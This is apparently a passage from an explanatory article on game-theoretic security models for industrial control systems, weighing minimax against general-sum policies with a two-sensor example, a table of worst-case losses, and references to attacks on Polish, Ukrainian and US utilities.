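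The review's main finding is that the models largely leave out the uncertainty that matters in each application, above all about the attacker's identity, goals and abilities. Collins and colleagues also criticise work on intrusion detectors that solves the problem for one fixed set of numbers and does not explain how to update them. They recommend building models on data that defenders already have, such as noisy detector signals and standard severity scores for software flaws.

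The survey *Information Security Games* (Galinkin, 2021) sorts 12 models by what the players know. In eight of them, the players know each other's possible strategies and payoffs. But Galinkin writes that defenders rarely know an attacker's objective, which makes the attacker's payoffs hard to model.

Collins and colleagues base their claim that defenders rarely use these models on their own knowledge of the field, not on a survey of companies. The papers also concern computer networks more than physical plants. Niu and colleagues point out that game models have been used in other kinds of security, such as protecting airports. But the Polish case fits the criticism well. Specialists still disagreed about who was responsible months after the attack, so a plant's staff could hardly have written down the attacker's preferences beforehand.

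### What a minimax policy needs to know

A defender who only wants a worst-case guarantee needs less information, because the linear program for a minimax policy uses only the list of attacks and the defender's own losses. A Polish plant could therefore compute such a policy without knowing which group might attack it or why. A defender needs more information to compute a general-sum equilibrium, as in the chemical-plant game, because it depends on the intruder's payoffs and on prior beliefs that both sides in effect share.

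This reply deals with the attacker's preferences but not its capabilities, which are what the attack set lists. The real attacks suggest adding an entry that most of the games leave out, stopping the controller altogether. Suppose that this causes a loss of 12 in the two-sensor game, whichever sensor the controller was using. The linear program gets a third inequality, 12 ≤ v. The lowest possible ceiling is now 12, and every choice of p reaches it, so the minimax criterion no longer favors any policy. The designer can still choose p = 1/3 to limit the damage from the other two attacks. But only measures outside the game, such as backups and manual operation, can reduce the 12, and these limited the damage in Ukraine and Poland.

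The guarantee also depends on estimates of the defender's losses, which may be wrong. Suppose the designer estimates a loss of 10 at sensor A and so has the controller rely on A with probability p = 1/3, but the true loss is 20. If the attacker falsifies A, the expected loss is 20 × 1/3 = 6.67, twice the guaranteed maximum. Always relying on B would have limited the loss to 5. With the correct estimate, the controller would rely on A one time in five, and the worst-case expected loss would be 4.

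The table gives the worst-case expected loss for different true losses at A, with the loss at B still 5.

| True loss at A | Computed mix (p = 1/3) | Always B | Correct mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.33 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 15 | 5.00 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 5 | 4.00 |
| 40 | 13.33 | 5 | 4.44 |

Overestimating the loss at A does limited harm, because it only makes the policy more cautious about A than necessary. Underestimating it is worse, because the expected loss from an attack on A grows in proportion to the true loss. Once the true loss exceeds 15, the computed mix is worse than never using A.

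Always relying on sensor B protects only against mistakes about sensor A. If the true loss is 10 at both sensors, always using B risks a loss of 10, the computed mix risks 6.67, and the correct half-and-half mix risks 5.

A designer who can put a range on a loss can account for the uncertainty by solving the game with the top of the range. If the loss at A is between 10 and 20, the designer computes the policy for 20, which gives p = 1/5 and a worst case of at most 4 anywhere in the range. If the true loss is 10, this policy's worst case is 4 instead of 3.33, a modest increase. The method works only if the top of the range is right.

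Setting that range can be difficult even after an attack. A senior Polish minister said that the December attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record, while CERT Polska found that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the grid. Both may be right, since a heat plant's customers can lose supply while the national grid stays stable, but the two assessments would lead to very different numbers in the table. The same outage also does more harm in a cold spell, and the damage at the US water utilities depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation, according to the FBI and EPA. An operator can test that switch in a drill, so its effect is easier to estimate than anything about the attacker.
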